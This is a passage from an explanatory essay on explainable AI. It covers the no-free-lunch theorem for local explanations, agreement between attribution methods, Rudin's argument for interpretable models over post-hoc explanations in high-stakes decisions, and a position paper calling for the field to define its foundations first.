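Han and colleagues then prove a "no free lunch" theorem. Let d(f, G) be the largest error, over all inputs, of the best linear model. However well an explanation fits f in one neighbourhood, there is another where its largest error is at least d(f, G). For example, if the lender's customers have debts between 0 and 40, every linear stand-in is wrong by at least 5 points for at least one customer. The stand-in built from the applicant's gradient is exact for everyone with a late mark, but off by 10 points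 for a person with no debt and no late mark.

The theorem implies that asking which method is best is pointless without specifying which altered inputs matter. It does not imply that an explanation is poor near the input it explains. The choice of test also largely determines which method does best. On life expectancy data, the methods in the last two rows of the table did best when Han and colleagues tested them by setting features to zero, while the plain gradient and SmoothGrad did best when the test added noise.

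To narrow the choice, Han and colleagues propose a rule called *model recovery*, under which the explanation of a linear model should return that model. For continuous features, methods that add noise satisfy this rule. The others return each weight multiplied by the feature's value, so Han and colleagues recommend against using them without modification. For yes-or-no features, they recommend methods that switch features on and off.

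Model recovery is a good requirement for someone who wants to predict the effects of changes, but not for every user of attributions. For the applicant's colleague, who has an income of 30, a debt of 10 and no late mark, the lender's formula reduces to income − debt. A method that meets this requirement returns the weights 1 and −1. A method that fails it returns 30 and −10, which is the right answer if he wants to know how his score of 20 came about.

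Some disagreements disappear if the explanation covers a better-chosen group of cases. *GRANITE* (2026) describes a method that searches for regions of the input space where explanations agree. For the lender's customers, separating people with a late mark from people without one is enough. Within each group the formula is a plain weighted sum, so the Shapley value, Integrated Gradients and gradient × difference give identical shares when the reference input comes from the same group. Some disagreements can remain after the groups are separated, because correlated features can cause them even without interactions, as in the reminder letter example.

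### Does agreement show that an explanation is true?

Schuster and Boge (2025), in *How can we trust opaque systems?*, make agreement a requirement. They borrow the idea from science, where a result is more credible if several methods with different weaknesses all produce it. Their criterion of *explanatory robustness* requires methods with the same goal to give the same explanation of the same decision, and different explanations of different decisions. They state the requirement of sameness as

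d(X(z), φ(X̂(z))) < ε

where z is an input with its output, X and X̂ are the explanations from two methods, and φ converts one explanation into a form comparable with the other, for instance by turning Shapley values into a heatmap. The distance d between them must be smaller than a tolerance ε, which depends on the context.

Agreement could still be a coincidence, so Schuster and Boge also require each method to be robust by itself. It should explain similar cases similarly and clearly different cases differently. Some popular methods fail because their heatmaps barely change when a network's weights are randomised, so they explain different models in the same way. Other researchers found the opposite fault: heatmaps changed when a constant was added to the input, although the prediction stayed the same.

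The main objection is that methods may agree because they share an assumption. Schuster and Boge accept that all methods could give the same wrong explanation. The Shapley value and Integrated Gradients agree exactly about the loan applicant, but their agreement is weak confirmation because they share several axioms and the same reference input. Both also attribute the young patient's diagnosis entirely to her age. A physician who took this agreement as proof would only become more confident that youth is a sign of the disease.

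Developers can also produce agreement deliberately. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) lets them control how much explanation methods disagree about a model while training it. A model trained for agreement may be more convenient to explain, but the methods' agreement is poor evidence that their explanations are true, because the model was trained to produce it.

The condition that methods share a goal also raises a difficulty. Schuster and Boge's example of a shared goal is explaining an individual decision. By that standard, the applicant's gradient and her Shapley shares should agree, and the criterion would count against two correct explanations. A stricter reading would require the methods to use the same altered inputs and measure error in the same way. But then the eight methods that Han and colleagues studied would agree by construction, so their agreement would prove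 nothing.

Agreement between methods is more informative when the methods work differently but support the same testable claim. Suppose an attribution graph shows that a language model's answer depends on a name in the prompt, and replacing the name changes the answer. The two findings share few assumptions, so each supports the other.

Disagreement between explanations can also be useful. *XALIGN* (2026), which presents a visual tool for comparing explanations, treats it as a source of insight into the model. For example, a narrow LIME neighbourhood gives debt a weight of −1.5 for the applicant, and a wide one gives −1.25. A reader has to compare the two weights to see that debt does not count equally for everyone.

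Explanations can differ because of the model as well as the method. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) reports 93,510 comparisons on 24 datasets between models that made the same predictions. Their attributions still diverged, mainly because the models were of different types. This complicates the requirement that similar models receive similar explanations, since Schuster and Boge suggest that comparing outputs is usually enough to judge whether models are similar. Two lenders' models may make the same predictions even though one relies on debt and the other on monthly repayments, and explanations that hid this difference would be less faithful.

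### Should black boxes make high-stakes decisions?

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) proposes avoiding these problems by using interpretable models instead. She argues that an explanation of a black box must be wrong somewhere, because an explanation that always matched the black box could replace it. If an explanation model agrees with the black box in 90% of cases, one explanation in ten is wrong, and users cannot tell which.

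Even a stand-in that always agrees with the model may rely on different features. Many models that predict reoffending use age and criminal record, which are correlated with race in the data. A stand-in could use race to imitate such a model's predictions, and a judge would wrongly conclude that the model uses race. Rudin thinks that the news organisation ProPublica made this mistake with COMPAS. ProPublica fitted a linear model that depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race beyond the effects of age and criminal record.

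Rudin also objects that explanations can leave out too much. She shows two heatmaps for a photograph of a dog, one explaining the label "Siberian husky" and the other "transverse flute", and they look essentially the same. Papers usually show the heatmap only for the correct label, which makes it look more informative than it is.

Rudin's alternative to COMPAS is a list of three rules that a program called CORELS learned from data. The list predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. On data from Broward County in Florida, its error rates were similar to those of COMPAS. A judge can also see which factors the rules leave out. COMPAS leaves out the seriousness of the current charge, and she suspects that many judges do not know this.

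However, COMPAS is weaker evidence against explaining neural networks, because its problem is secrecy. Rudin notes that, according to its documentation, COMPAS would be an interpretable model if its owner published it.

The claim that every explanation must be wrong also applies mainly to explanations that stand in for a whole model. The counterfactual "With an income of 50, you would have got the loan" is completely true of the lender's formula, although it could not replace the formula. Rudin questions the usefulness of counterfactuals rather than their truth. She considers them generally insufficient for high-stakes decisions, partly because they do not help someone combine the model's score with facts that the model lacks.

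Krishna and colleagues' results give Rudin some support on accuracy. They trained a logistic regression, which applies a simple curve to a weighted sum, and a neural network on the same two tables of data. Both models correctly predicted a defendant's COMPAS risk group 84% of the time. On the credit data, the logistic regression was right 74% of the time and the network 70%, though this difference could be due to chance because there were only 200 test cases. The explanation methods disagreed about the neural networks at least as much as about the simpler models. A lender with similar data would gain little from a black box and would have more trouble explaining it.

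*In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) replies to the critics. It accepts that post-hoc explanations may not reproduce a model's exact reasoning, but argues that they have three benefits: users understand better how the system functions, teams of clinicians and AI become more accurate, and clinicians can justify decisions that rely on AI. The first is plausible, because a rough account of which inputs matter can be useful even if it misses the mechanism. The evidence for the second is weak, since heatmaps made little difference to clinicians' accuracy in the experiment on respiratory failure. The third depends on whether the explanation is true, because a convincing but false one would justify a decision with reasons that played no part in it.

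Both sides can agree about models that have no interpretable alternative. Moshkovitz and colleagues, who include Rudin, prefer interpretable models where they are feasible, but say that post hoc methods are often the only tools available for large language models. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) tries to change this by building interpretability into language models. It argues that post hoc methods can succeed in principle but offer no guarantee, because standard training rewards prediction without tying it to variables that an explanation could use.

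People still disagree about who has to show that an interpretable model is not good enough. Rudin suggests a rule against deploying a black box for certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate interpretable model exists. Her weaker proposal would require organisations that introduce black boxes to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. The weaker rule would be useful even to people who doubt her general claim, because it would produce the evidence needed to judge each case. She concedes that interpretable models can take considerable expertise and computing power to build, and that applying the stronger rule too broadly could discourage companies from useful work.

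In *Explainable AI Policy* (2024), Witzel, Gonnet and Snider likewise ask policymakers to distinguish between interpretable models and post hoc explanations, especially where the risks are high. All three are executives or senior staff at PolyML, a machine learning company with its own technology, so they have a commercial interest in such rules. Their advice covers traditional machine learning but not generative AI, where the choice between the two approaches is hardest.

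### Definitions first, or more methods?

Moshkovitz and colleagues locate the trouble earlier, in research that builds methods before deciding what they should achieve. Their position paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning supports this with counts from 617 papers. It extends the complaint that Ronge and colleagues made about four papers to a large part of the field:

| What the paper claims to do | Share of papers |
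|---|---|
| Propose a new method | 77% |
| Test faithfulness | 56% |
| Propose a new evaluation metric | 17% |
| Define explainability formally | 11% |
| Include a user study | 11% |

The shares are approximate. The language model answered 20 questions about each paper, and the researchers checked 25 answers by hand. That is about one per question, too few to establish how accurate any single row is. But the gap between 77% and 11% is too large for moderate errors to remove.

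Their survey of 34 researchers and practitioners found similar gaps in practice. Fifteen did not know how to check the quality of an explanation, and the same number had trouble explaining the results to end users. Eight had either not evaluated faithfulness or assumed it. Even so, 26 said explanations had helped them moderately or significantly. Moshkovitz and colleagues warn that people can be enthusiastic about explanations they misunderstand.

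They want researchers to define what an explanation is for, specify the properties it needs, test those properties and connect the explanation to an action. Their checklist for new papers includes a precise goal, claims that an experiment could refute, a suitable test of faithfulness, a concrete application and an evaluation with people in the intended setting. They do not call for a halt to new methods, and they exempt research that studies a model's internals purely to understand deep learning.

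The paper discusses three opposing views, one of which is that the field is too immature for foundations. On this view, many current methods are broken, so researchers should discard them and try new ones rather than waste effort refining them into a theory. Moshkovitz and colleagues answer that foundations can also be goals and tests for methods that nobody has invented yet, not just theorems about existing ones.

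Another view is that new methods bring quick practical benefits, whereas foundational work may take years. One reply is that long-term work can prevent wasted effort and unify scattered approaches. This is a reasonable long-term bet, but a developer who has to find a fault in a model this week needs a method that works now. LIME, for example, revealed that a classifier relied on words such as "Posting", even though there was no agreed definition of an explanation.

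The third view is that agreement on foundations can emerge from practice, as in deep learning, where successful techniques came before the theory behind them. Moshkovitz and colleagues think this is unlikely to happen in explainability, which has no sign of progress as clear as deep learning's improving predictions on shared benchmarks.

That reply supports measurement more than it supports definitions. Shapley's axioms were exact decades before anyone applied them to AI models, but they did not prevent disputes about how to handle absent features or which reference inputs to use. The definition of a counterfactual explanation is also precise, but it does not specify which distance to use. In both cases people still had to decide what the explanation was for.

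In *Explainability Research Must Focus on Foundations rather than Ad hoc Methods*, Srinivas (2026) recounts how the position paper came about. He and several of his co-authors organised a workshop on applications of explainability in 2023 and were surprised by how few application papers they received. He admits that his and his co-authors' own papers do not necessarily meet every item on the checklist. He hopes that explainability will one day have an equivalent of ImageNet, the image classification challenge that became a shared measure of progress in computer vision. ImageNet gave researchers a common task with known answers, but it did not define what it means to see. For explanations, such a task might be finding a fault that someone has planted in a model.
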